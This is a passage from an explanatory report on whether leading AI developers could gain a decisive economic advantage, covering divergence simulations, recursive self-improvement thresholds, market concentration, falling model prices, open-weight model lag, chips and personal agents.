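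| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 > −0.01, lead grows | 0.015 > 0.005, lead grows |

In the "stable gap" case, whether the lead grows depends on hardware. With unlimited chips, the gap on the logarithmic scale would double about every five years, taking the leader from twice as good to four times and then sixteen times as good. When hardware is scarce, the gap closes instead, but with a half-life of about 32 years, so it looks almost constant over a 20-year simulation. A modest increase in μ, from 0.05 to a little over 0.064, would make the lead grow even with scarce hardware.

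In the "development flywheel" scenario, the lead grows even though copying is fast and AI is no more productive than a human worker, because learning from use is so strong. A lead can therefore be self-reinforcing even when AI does not improve itself.

Neither test includes the size of the lead, so a lead of any size grows if the test is met and shrinks if it isn't. This differs from the gw² model of wealth, in which a group had to pass a certain share before it could grow. The tipping point here is a value of the feedback parameters, so a competition authority could not find it by looking at market shares.

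### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true parameter values, so Sytsma drew each one independently and at random from a wide range. The 4,000 draws were divided among head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months and between fast and slow capital. As a marker of extreme dominance, Sytsma recorded whether the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. A leader that started level with the follower would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to get there.

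| Head start | Lead shrinks (fast / slow capital) | 100-fold income gap (fast / slow capital) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 52.8% / 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 56.6% / 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 62.0% / 58.4% |

A longer head start hardly changes how often leads shrink, as expected if the parameters alone determine whether a lead grows or shrinks. But it makes an extreme gap within 20 years more likely.

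In the remaining runs, between 16 and 38 percent of the total, the lead was growing but had not reached 100-fold. The leader in these runs was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years, an ordinary difference between two rich countries. "Divergence" in this model can therefore be very slow, and the share of diverging runs overstates how many end in anything like dominance.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had self-reinforcing technology (a positive λx). The hardware moat accounted for 80 of the others and the development flywheel for two. The flywheel is rare because growing deployment soon uses up the available hardware, and then income and investment take over. Sytsma's summary for RAND's newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a 100-fold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing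 technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest cases took about three years.

### What a rival could do

Sytsma then let the follower respond, starting when the leader became five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" represents measures such as advanced chip controls and supply chain restrictions. At medium strength, it cuts β and μ by 20 percent, tightens the hardware bottleneck, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. "Ecosystem containment" represents efforts to keep the leader's AI out of other markets through technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access. At medium strength, it cuts β by 10 percent and ρ by 20 percent, and lowers λz by 0.02. For both policies, the strong version's effects are 1.5 times as large as the medium version's, and the weak version's are half as large.

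The table shows how often each policy averted a 100-fold gap within the 20 years:

| Policy | Self-reinforcing technology | No self-reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Containment failed because two of the three parameters it changes, ρ and λz, don't appear in the scarce-hardware test, and nearly all the cases without self-reinforcement were hardware moats. Containment might do better if chips were plentiful.

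Denial does badly against self-reinforcing technology partly because it reduces self-reinforcement only slightly. Values of λx could be as high as 0.5, and even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06. A leader whose λx fell from 0.3 to 0.24 would keep pulling away. The simulations don't test whether a much larger reduction would prevent this.

Preventing a 100-fold gap within 20 years is also easier than restoring balance. In the case of the development flywheel with scarce hardware, strong denial leaves βμ at 0.0441, above the 0.0416 on the other side of the inequality, so the lead still grows. But the gap takes more than a century to double, compared with four and a half years without denial. For a follower, that may be nearly as good as convergence, unless the policy later lapses.

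Sytsma concludes that when a follower acts may matter more than how forcefully it acts. The evidence for this is mixed. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial averted the 100-fold gap about 25 percent of the time if it began early, more than twice the rate at a five-fold gap. Without self-reinforcement, the success of strong denial hardly depended on timing over the early starting points, whereas going from weak to strong tripled the success rate at a five-fold gap. (Those percentages come from only about 80 runs.)

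These are also interventions that a rival would make rather than a regulator. An authority with power over the leader could require it to share technology, which would make λx more negative, or limit how much of its extra income it spent on hardware, which would lower μ. In the flywheel example with scarce hardware, cutting μ alone by nearly two-thirds would make the lead shrink. For copying alone to do the same, the technology gap would have to halve every nine months instead of every three and a half years. Nobody has estimated whether any actual law would have effects that large.

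### How much the assumptions decide

The share of runs that end in a 100-fold gap depends on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the parameters, so it is not the probability of such a gap. The range for λx matters most. It runs from −0.30 to 0.50, and five-eighths of it is positive. In these simulations, a positive λx meets the test for divergence whatever the other parameters are, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 leads were bound to grow.

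About 78 percent of those 2,500 runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the other 1,500. The overall figure of 51 percent averages these two rates. It would have been about 24 percent if only a quarter of the draws had been self-reinforcing and the rates within each group had stayed the same.

The lower end of the range for λx comes from research on how quickly knowledge becomes obsolete, but the upper end has no historical precedent. To calculate the upper end, Sytsma starts with software progress of 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale. Automating AI research then makes this progress four times as fast for the leader alone, which adds 3 × 1.4 a year. Half of this progress counts towards the technology gap, and a quarter of the extra speed survives copying. The upper end is therefore 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53, rounded down to 0.5. The quarter is an assumption,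 and if only a tenth of the extra speed survived, the upper end would be about 0.2.

The units also seem mismatched, because the calculation gives the speed at which the leader pulls away, while λx multiplies the existing gap. The two give the same result only if the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. For larger leads, a λx of 0.5 widens the gap much faster than the calculation supports.

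Keeping λx constant for 20 years matters just as much. If the leader's technology starts out 10 percent better and λx is 0.25, the lead grows to 22 percent after three years of self-reinforcement, but after 20 years the leader's technology is more than a million times as good. Sytsma acknowledges that the equations are a first approximation and that, if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap could become very large but finite instead of growing endlessly.

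Other limitations affect whether the results apply to companies. Blocs, unlike companies, don't go bankrupt, merge or lose staff to competitors. Sytsma assumes competitive markets within each bloc, which excludes the market power that competition law exists to control. He also doesn't examine who within a bloc receives the income. The model leaves out trade, alliances and most institutional responses, and it assumes that AI systems always work as their operators intend. Sytsma presents the results as a description of competitive pressures, and explicitly not as a forecast or a claim that dominance would be permanent.

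The follower is also rather passive, since its own research appears only as a force that closes the gap. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, gives the follower its own equation. The follower starts six months behind, advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, and can overtake the leader. The model measures the lead in months, but the gap in capability can grow even when that lead stays constant. If AI doubles in capability each year, a six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable. If progress speeds up to tenfold a year, the same lead makes it more than three times as capable.

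*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), a simulation comparing China and the United States, reaches a more favourable result for the follower. In it, the American lead in output is stable as long as AI assists human workers. Once AI produces independently, the number of AI agents and their ability matter most, and China has considerable potential to catch up because both are growing quickly there. Sytsma also assumes that AI can work without people, but mostly finds divergence. AI's independence from human workers therefore doesn't determine whether the gap widens or narrows. That depends on which bloc can expand faster, which is largely an assumption in both simulations.

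### If AI cannot fully replace human labour

Sytsma's main model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so that more AI always means proportionally more effective labour. An appendix relaxes this. A given percentage increase in deployment then raises effective labour by only a fraction s of that percentage:

s = (ηa)^ε / (1 + (ηa)^ε)

Here ηa is the amount of AI labour per human, adjusted for productivity, and ε describes how easily AI and human labour replace each other, where 1 means perfectly. If ε is 0.5, s is 0.5 when AI and humans contribute equal amounts of labour, and 0.91 when AI contributes 100 times as much. The loops that run through deployment start weak but approach full strength as AI spreads. Sytsma infers that imperfect substitution would change the timing and form of a decisive advantage but would not rule it out.

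This conclusion holds only if ε is positive. If some human work is indispensable, so that extra AI achieves little without more people, ε is negative and s falls as AI contributes more. With ε at −1, s is again 0.5 when the contributions are equal, but about 0.01 when AI supplies 100 times as much. The leader would then gain almost nothing from further deployment. The appendix derives the formula but has no new simulations, so it does not show how often a 100-fold gap would last if human work were indispensable.

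### Whether AI research already reinforces itself

Much depends on whether λx is positive, so it needs to be measured. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues come closest to measuring it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), where they examine when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power.

In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. Research may also become harder as the easy discoveries run out. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

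- the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort
- the increase in effective research effort from more capable AI
- the increase in AI capability from better algorithms

Cunningham and colleagues put the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the third, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

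Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

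This is reassuring, but the margin is smaller than it looks. The 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been rising. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19 percent per point, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues use a tripling each year, but one of the estimates they list is tenfold. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent average.

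The wider evidence is also mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. But they expect that a shortage of good data or of computing power for experiments, or diminishing returns, could weaken the loop. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* bases the conclusion in its title on two case studies, and notes that most tests of AI systems as researchers use narrow tasks with easily verified answers.

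The threshold of 1 is related to RAND's λx but distinct from it. If two AI developers have equal staff and computing power and share nothing, the leader progresses faster when the product of the three numbers is above 1, and its lead widens. When the product is below 1, the follower progresses faster because the discoveries it still has to make are easier. Copying also helps the follower, so a product above 1 is necessary but not sufficient for a positive λx between developers with equal staff and computing power.

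On this reading, the estimate for 2026 implies a negative λx, as in roughly 1,500 of the RAND runs. About 5 percent of those runs reached a 100-fold gap. The comparison is loose because RAND's other parameters are also mostly guesses.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI progress might accelerate only in narrow skills, such as optimising algorithms. A lead in research would then widen the income gap much less than in the RAND model, where better technology raises the productivity of all labour.

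Their rough calculation also leaves out the loop from revenue to computing power, which they expect to be slower. The calculation is therefore not evidence against a hardware moat. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors, not customers, provide most of their budgets. Reliance on investors could weaken the moat, since they can finance a promising follower as easily as a leader, but it could also strengthen the moat if they prefer to back whoever is ahead.

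### When improvements spread between organisations

Feedback may also run through a whole industry. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a "recursive reproduction number", which resembles the number epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

R = χa/σ

The recursive gain, a, measures how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later AI research. The fraction χ is the part of this gain that reaches the next system after testing, integration and training. The remaining term, σ, measures how quickly research gets harder. If a is 6, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, then R is 1.5, and each small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. If a is 3 instead, R is 0.75, and the effect dies away.

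More money or computing power can speed up progress without changing R. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that AI research has become self-amplifying, and a field that has just crossed the threshold may look much as it did before. The amplification can also be temporary, because σ rises as research gets harder and R may fall back below 1. Whoever gained a lead in the meantime still keeps the capability they built.

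With several organisations, whether progress amplifies itself also depends on how improvements at each one affect the others. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and an improvement at either one also produces 0.4 of an improvement at the other. Each laboratory alone is below the threshold of 1. But if both improve by one unit, each gains 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from its rival's in the next cycle, a total of 1.1, so the field as a whole amplifies its own progress.

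This acceleration need not concentrate capability, because the sharing that drives it also narrows the gap between laboratories. In the same example, a laboratory that is one unit ahead leads by only 0.7 − 0.4, or 0.3 units, in the next cycle.

Burtsev simulates three arrangements, including one in which closed laboratories share little and another, an open network, in which three organisations share a great deal. In the closed case, the leading laboratory starts exactly at the threshold, and the gap between the laboratories gradually widens. The open network puts 20 percent less effort into research, yet takes 2.8 years to get from AGI to a much more capable "superintelligence", compared with 6.1 years in the closed case. These durations are illustrative because, according to Burtsev, nobody has directly measured the recursive gain or how quickly research gets harder.

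A government that wanted both to slow AI down and to prevent concentration could therefore face a conflict. If it halved the transfer between the two laboratories from 0.4 to 0.2, their combined reproduction number would fall from 1.1 to 0.9, and the field would no longer amplify its own progress. But 50 percent of any lead would survive each cycle, up from 30 percent.

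## What market data show about AI firms

Nobody has directly measured the advantage that size gives an AI company, but several years of prices and market shares for AI models give some indirect evidence about how long a lead lasts. This evidence is much better for models than for the chips and data centres behind them.

### Why economists expect concentration

The more customers an AI company has, the less it spends on training per customer. If training costs 300 million dollars and serving a customer costs 10 dollars a year, a company with 100 million customers spends 13 dollars on each in the first year, while a company with 10 million spends 40. The same model can also write code, summarise documents and answer customers' questions, so a company that sells to many industries can spread the training cost further. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) concludes that these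 economies of scale and scope may push the market towards greater concentration.

Developers also need computing power, data and skilled researchers, all of which are scarce. A leader with more revenue can buy more of each, and its users' questions and corrections provide data that rivals can't buy. Korinek and Vipra also discuss the dangers that the market tips towards a single company and that companies active in several layers of the supply chain favour their own products. For instance, a cloud provider could reserve the best chips for its own model, or a phone maker could install its own assistant on every phone.

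These forces did not keep anyone far ahead for long in the first two years. When Korinek and Vipra circulated a first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technological lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard where people judge which of two models gave the better answer. The leaderboard uses the rating system from chess, in which a model that is Δ points ahead wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). OpenAI's best model was 37 points ahead of Google's, so it had a 55 percent chance of winning a comparison. (Many everyday requests are easy, so the leaderboard could miss larger differences on hard tasks.)

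Scarce inputs did not keep newcomers out either. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, reached third place on the leaderboard within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra see this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can reach the frontier, though few people can raise that much. Scarce talent can even help spread capability beyond the leading firm, because researchers leave and start rivals. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which briefly topped the same leaderboard in March 2024.

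Many observers thought that prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of running the models. Low prices are good for customers but leave developers little to pay for training, so investors have to cover the difference. A developer whose investors stop funding it has to leave the market or sell itself to a richer company. Fierce price competition might therefore lead to a wave of exits like the one Beraja and Buera describe.

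### A falling concentration index

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, followed the market for inference, which means running trained models for customers. The HHI, the standard index of concentration, fell by more than half in three years:

| Quarter | HHI | Number of equal firms with the same HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| Early 2024 | 3,215 | 3.1 |
| Mid-2024 (third quarter) | 2,650 | 3.8 |
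| Early 2025 | 2,290 | 4.4 |
| Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |

Over the same period, OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent, and the combined share of the four largest companies fell from about 95 to 81 percent. OpenAI's decline accounts for the whole fall in the index. Its contribution dropped from 4,225 points to 1,156, while the other companies' combined contribution rose from 333 to 930. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, grew from zero to 13 percent of the market within 18 months.

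If this market had a tipping point below 65 percent, OpenAI's lead should have grown, but it shrank. This is fairly good evidence that early dominance in models did not reinforce itself, though it would be stronger if the market shares were more reliable. Du had no data on how much inference each company sold and estimated the shares from a proxy that the paper does not describe.

The index fell by 1,343 points in the first year, 925 in the second and only 204 in the third. Du calls the market "self-correcting" and sees less urgency for antitrust action, at least in the medium term. The figures do not support that much optimism, because the decline would also slow if the market were settling into an oligopoly of about five large companies. Du classes an index of 2,086 as "moderately concentrated" using a cut-off of 2,500, but the market is still highly concentrated by the current American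 cut-off of 1,800.

### Falling prices

In June 2020, OpenAI charged 60 dollars per million input tokens for GPT-3. By February 2025, Google charged 10 cents for the far better Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 600-fold decline. Du finds that prices halve about every 1.1 years among the cheapest models and every 1.5 years in the middle of the market, but show almost no trend among the most expensive models.

A newcomer can undercut a leader in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1 cost 15 dollars per million input tokens in late 2024, and DeepSeek then offered its R1 model for 55 cents. Du infers that o1's high price reflected market power rather than cost. That may be partly right, but DeepSeek might have had much lower costs than OpenAI or sold at a loss. The premium also returned in the next quarter, when OpenAI's o3 cost 10 dollars, about 23 times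 the average price of models without reasoning.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that the price of a given level of capability falls by about 71 percent a year because new models offer more for the money. Developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Weighted by use, the prices of these existing models rose by about 11 percent a year. Customers therefore benefit only as long as several developers can afford to keep releasing new models.

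### What OpenRouter's traffic shows

Much of the evidence on market shares comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from nearly every major developer. Customers can switch models by changing one line of text. Traffic on OpenRouter changed substantially during 2026.

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, cites a study which found that closed models processed about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025. Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.23 for open models. At those prices, closed models would have taken about 97 percent of spending. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who put closed models' share of revenue at 96 percent.

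Taboga also estimates that closed models from four leading American laboratories (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) fell from 62 percent of tokens in January 2026 to 23 percent in July. These figures are not directly comparable with the 80 percent, which includes every closed model. But OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) confirms the reversal with a consistent measure. Open-weight models rose from 31 percent of tokens in early December 2025 to 78 percent in late November 2026.

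| Period | Share of OpenRouter's market | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| May–September 2025 | All closed models, by tokens | about 80% |
| January 2025 | Closed models of four US laboratories, by tokens | 64% |
| January 2026 | The same | 62% |
| July 2026 | The same | 23% |
| Late November 2026 | All closed models, by tokens | 22% |
| 2026 | All closed models, by spending | nearly 75% |

The weekly volume of the four American laboratories grew almost fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion, but the rest of the market grew much faster.

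Closed models still earn most of the money. If they process 22 percent of tokens and take nearly three-quarters of spending, customers pay around ten times as much per token for them as for open models. Counting tokens exaggerates the shift because AI agents re-read their instructions, files and earlier work at every step. According to OpenRouter, agents sent 79 percent of tokens in November 2026 but accounted for 54 percent of spending. A developer could therefore lose most of its token traffic and still keep much of the income that pays for its next model.

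Open-weight use can grow without reducing concentration. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that two DeepSeek models processed about 80 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens in one November week. That is 38 percent, more than Du's estimate of OpenAI's share of the inference market in early 2026. Those two models alone would contribute over 1,460 points to an HHI based on tokens.

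Confident claims about where this market will settle have not held up well. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models had reached about a third of tokens by late 2025, and described an equilibrium at roughly 30 percent. In January 2026, Brookings argued that closed providers keep their customers because switching is costly and risky. Within a year, most of OpenRouter's traffic had moved.

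OpenRouter's customers, however, switch models unusually readily. Most are application developers who chose a marketplace because it lets them switch, and many use several models at once. The platform's data exclude sales through AI developers' own interfaces and through cloud providers, consumer apps, and models that companies run on their own machines. A bank that has spent months testing one model under a negotiated contract will probably not switch to a slightly better one.

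Aubakirova and colleagues nevertheless call the platform a "representative lens" on the use of language models. Their study is a joint project of OpenRouter, which benefits when customers mix models, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Zhang and colleagues are more careful and say their results apply to revenue that rivals can contest.

### How long a lead lasts

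Zhang and colleagues used the same marketplace data to measure how quickly a model loses value. They tracked each version of a model separately, since its abilities are fixed on release. A "frontier" version, one in the top tenth by capability when it appears, loses half its revenue share within 12 weeks of its launch period and about 96 percent within a year. But developers keep serving versions for a median of 16 months.

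To find out who took the lost share, Zhang and colleagues had to tell whether a version had become less attractive or its competitors had become more attractive. They assumed that versions at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices stay equally attractive. If these old versions together lose 5 percent of their share in a week, the alternatives must have improved by that much, so any other version that also loses 5 percent has not itself become less attractive.

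By this method, newer models from rival developers took about four-fifths of the lost share. Their share stays between 76 and 90 percent for most definitions of an old version, but drops to 53 percent if only versions at least a year old count. The developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers move between models from the same company. (The estimates for the two groups come from different versions of the calculation and need not add up to 100 percent.)

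Customers on this marketplace are very sensitive to quality. At the same price, a model that is one standard deviation more capable than another gets about 15 times the other's share, and an advantage of a quarter of a standard deviation roughly doubles the share. At any given moment, the market is winner-take-most. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet held more than 80 percent of paid revenue in early 2025, but lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

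What makes such a lead temporary is that rivals keep improving. Zhang and colleagues derive a simple formula for how fast a version's share falls:

decay rate = θ(1 − s)g

Here θ measures how sensitive customers are to capability, s is the version's share, and g is how fast the alternatives improve. The estimate of θ is 2.74. If a version has a 10 percent share and the alternatives improve by one standard deviation a year, the rate is 2.74 × 0.9 × 1, or about 2.5, and the version loses 92 percent of its share in a year. If the alternatives improved only a quarter as fast, it would lose 46 percent. A leader whose rivals could no longer obtain chips or money would therefore keep its customers much longer, even if those customers were just as sensitive to capability as before.

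The decay also varies between uses. A frontier version loses half its share in about 9 weeks in programming but 29 weeks in role-play, and in translation its share does not decay in the first year. The figure for the whole platform mostly reflects programming, which makes up half of the traffic that OpenRouter has classified by use.

Companies keep their position better than individual models do. After a release puts a developer ahead of its main competitors, its lead in capability shrinks at a rate of 0.5 to 0.7 a year and halves in 12 to 17 months. In RAND's equations, this would be a λx of −0.5 to −0.7, well below −0.30, the lowest value in Sytsma's simulations. A lead that fades this fast would be hard to sustain through learning from use alone. But the comparison probably makes leads look more fragile than they are, because Zhang and colleagues start measuring just after a release, when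 a lead is at its largest and rivals' next models may be nearly ready.

The extra revenue from such a release does not measurably decline within a year, because it carries over to the developer's later versions. This matters for concentration because the developer can use that revenue to buy computing power long after losing its original lead in capability.

Models become obsolete quickly, which also makes it expensive to stay in the market. Zhang and colleagues estimate that between three-quarters and six-sevenths of spending on new versions only replaces value that competing models have destroyed. A company that cannot afford to train a new model every few months will soon have little to sell. The number of companies able to make models could therefore shrink even while models keep overtaking one another.

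### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models limit what a leading AI firm can charge, because anyone can run them and many companies compete to host them. The further they trail the best closed models, the weaker that limit is. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (2026) found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

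Even a three-month lag in capability can lose a model a lot of business. On the scale that Zhang and colleagues use, the average capability of the models in paid use rises by roughly one standard deviation a year, so a three-month lag is about a quarter of a standard deviation. That is enough for a closed model to get twice the open-weight model's share at the same price. Open-weight models compensate by being much cheaper on average.

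Some of their progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three competitors, Moonshot AI (the developer of Kimi), DeepSeek and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and said they focused on coding, tool use and the reasoning that agents need. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later did especially well in these areas. Taboga notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3.

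Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters (2026) cited an unnamed American official as saying that Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

Taboga gives a technical reason to doubt that copying alone could be enough. A model trained to imitate another learns what to do in situations that the original encountered, but not how to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake at each step, it will make at least one in about 10 percent of ten-step tasks and 63 percent of hundred-step tasks. Developers also increasingly hide their models' reasoning, which would be the most useful material to copy. Open-weight models' longer lag in cybersecurity, where an attack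 can take many steps, fits this argument, but their makers may also train them less for such tasks.

The answer affects how long the gap will stay short. If followers depend on distillation, the leaders could slow them by restricting access, and followers would find it difficult to overtake a model they were copying. If followers keep up mainly through their own research, restrictions will slow them much less. One test would be whether the lag grows after developers hide more of their models' reasoning or block suspicious accounts.

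Unreleased models may make the true gap larger than any of these figures. Zhang and colleagues model developers as releasing a new version only when it is sufficiently better than the last, because each release has a fixed cost for evaluation, safety work and setup. Between releases, a developer's best internal model is therefore ahead of the one it sells. If the leading closed developer's internal model were four months ahead of its public one, an open-weight model three months behind the public one would be seven months behind the internal one. Developers of open-weight models may also hold some back, which would narrow the gap.

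### Chips and computing power

There are good reasons to expect market positions to be steadier lower in the supply chain. According to Brookings, three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing capability. If the three were equal in size, they would contribute about 1,480 points to an HHI, so the index for cloud computing might well be lower than Du's 2,086 for models. The greater concern is how long the three companies keep their positions. The Brookings figure covers all cloud computing, and ownership of AI chips may be more or less concentrated.

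Hardware keeps its value for much longer than a model. The largest technology companies write off servers over five to six years, although investors dispute whether AI chips last that long. A frontier model loses half of its revenue share in 12 weeks. The scale of investment also makes it hard for newcomers to catch up. Zhang and colleagues cite plans by the four largest American cloud providers to invest about 325 billion dollars in 2025, and forecasts of more than 500 billion for 2026.

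Nvidia's revenue rose from 44 billion dollars in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to 82 billion a year later, according to Taboga. In November 2026, Xinhua reported a quarter with revenue of 115.8 billion and net income of 65.3 billion, or 56 percent of revenue. In 2024, by contrast, model developers could barely cover the cost of running their models. Nvidia's high profits suggest that its customers have few alternatives for now, but they also encourage those customers to design their own chips. Revenue does not measure Nvidia's market share, and sales figures exclude chips that companies make for their own use.

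Share prices roughly indicate which companies investors expect a new competitor to hurt. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent within days, apparently because investors concluded that good models might need far fewer chips. Demand for chips nevertheless kept growing. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Nvidia fell only 4.6 percent, and the largest losses that Taboga recorded were at two other Chinese AI companies, Zhipu AI (35 percent) and MiniMax (17 percent). Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also make models but have other large businesses, barely moved.

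Taboga's explanation is that customers need tools, fast and reliable computing, and a supplier they can hold responsible, as well as a model. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after releasing K3 because it could not meet demand. If this explanation is right, a strong open-weight model mainly threatens small companies that sell only models, and could strengthen the giants' relative position. Taboga does not claim that the releases caused these losses, because other news, including a wider fall in semiconductor shares, affected prices over the same days.

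CCIA's *Generative AI* (2026), written by the consultancy RBB Economics, is more reassuring about the industry as a whole. It finds the evidence consistent with "effective competition" and recommends vigilance rather than broad, pre-emptive regulation. CCIA is a trade association for communications and technology companies, which have an interest in that conclusion. The report's main points are that prices are falling fast, leaders keep losing their place and start-ups win most new revenue from applications. Independent research on models supports the first two points. But all three concern models and applications, so they do little to show whether anyone can challenge the owners of chips and data centres.

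### Personal agents

Consumers may find it harder to switch providers as they move from chatbots to personal agents, which can shop, book travel and send messages for them. Colville (2026) notes in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released such agents since mid-2026.

A chatbot user who changes provider mostly loses old conversations. Someone who changes agents may also have to reconnect email, calendar and payment accounts, set permissions again, and wait for the new agent to learn their habits. The company that owns the agent may also control some of those accounts. Colville counts 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products around the two companies' assistants, and argues that many of them steer people towards the company's own services or share data with its assistant on terms that rivals can't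 get.

AI agents could bring back customer lock-in, an advantage that has been weak among models. A company with the second-best model could keep its users because its agent already has access to everything they own. If most people let one agent choose where they shop, its owner could also charge merchants for access to those shoppers, much as app stores charge developers.

These are arguments about incentives, and nobody has yet measured how hard it is for people to switch agents. Colville's article draws on a report for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Early adoption is fast. CNA reported in October 2026 that, according to Meta's chief executive, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the company's Muse agent in a month and a half. But adoption figures don't show how easily people can leave. Better evidence would be how many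 users change agents after a price rise, or how many keep two agents connected to the same accounts.

### Four possible markets

Gahntz considers two questions to be decisive for the future of the AI market: how interchangeable models become, and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. The possible answers give four scenarios, including the market like crude oil mentioned earlier. The last column below suggests what each would look like in the data:

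| Scenario | Models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Expected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Little | The best model earns a small premium, and newcomers keep reaching the frontier |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | A lot | The premium is small, but few developers remain |
| Specialized Frontiers | Mostly, except in specialist fields | Little | Different developers lead in different fields and earn lasting premiums there |
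| Big AI | No | A lot | A few developers earn a large premium, and others fall further behind |

According to Gahntz, only one of four scenarios, Big AI, would justify the very high valuations of the leading AI laboratories, while chip and compute providers do well in all four. Gahntz is a senior adviser at the Economic Democracy Fund and a senior fellow at Mozilla, and writes in a personal capacity.

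The evidence on whether models are interchangeable is mixed. A three-month lag suggests that they are becoming close substitutes. Zhang and colleagues also found that customers became less sensitive to capability after May 2025, with θ falling from 3.19 to 2.56. But customers who pay ten times as much per token for closed models evidently do not regard them as interchangeable with open ones. They may be paying for better answers, or for reliability and a familiar supplier. Comparing what the same customers pay for equally capable open and closed models would help to distinguish these explanations.

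Recognising the Specialized Frontiers scenario would require separate rankings and prices for fields such as law, medicine and engineering. The scenario would become unlikely if the same few general models led in all of them. The differences in decay between programming and translation show that customers care more about having the newest model for some uses than for others, but not that each use has its own leader.

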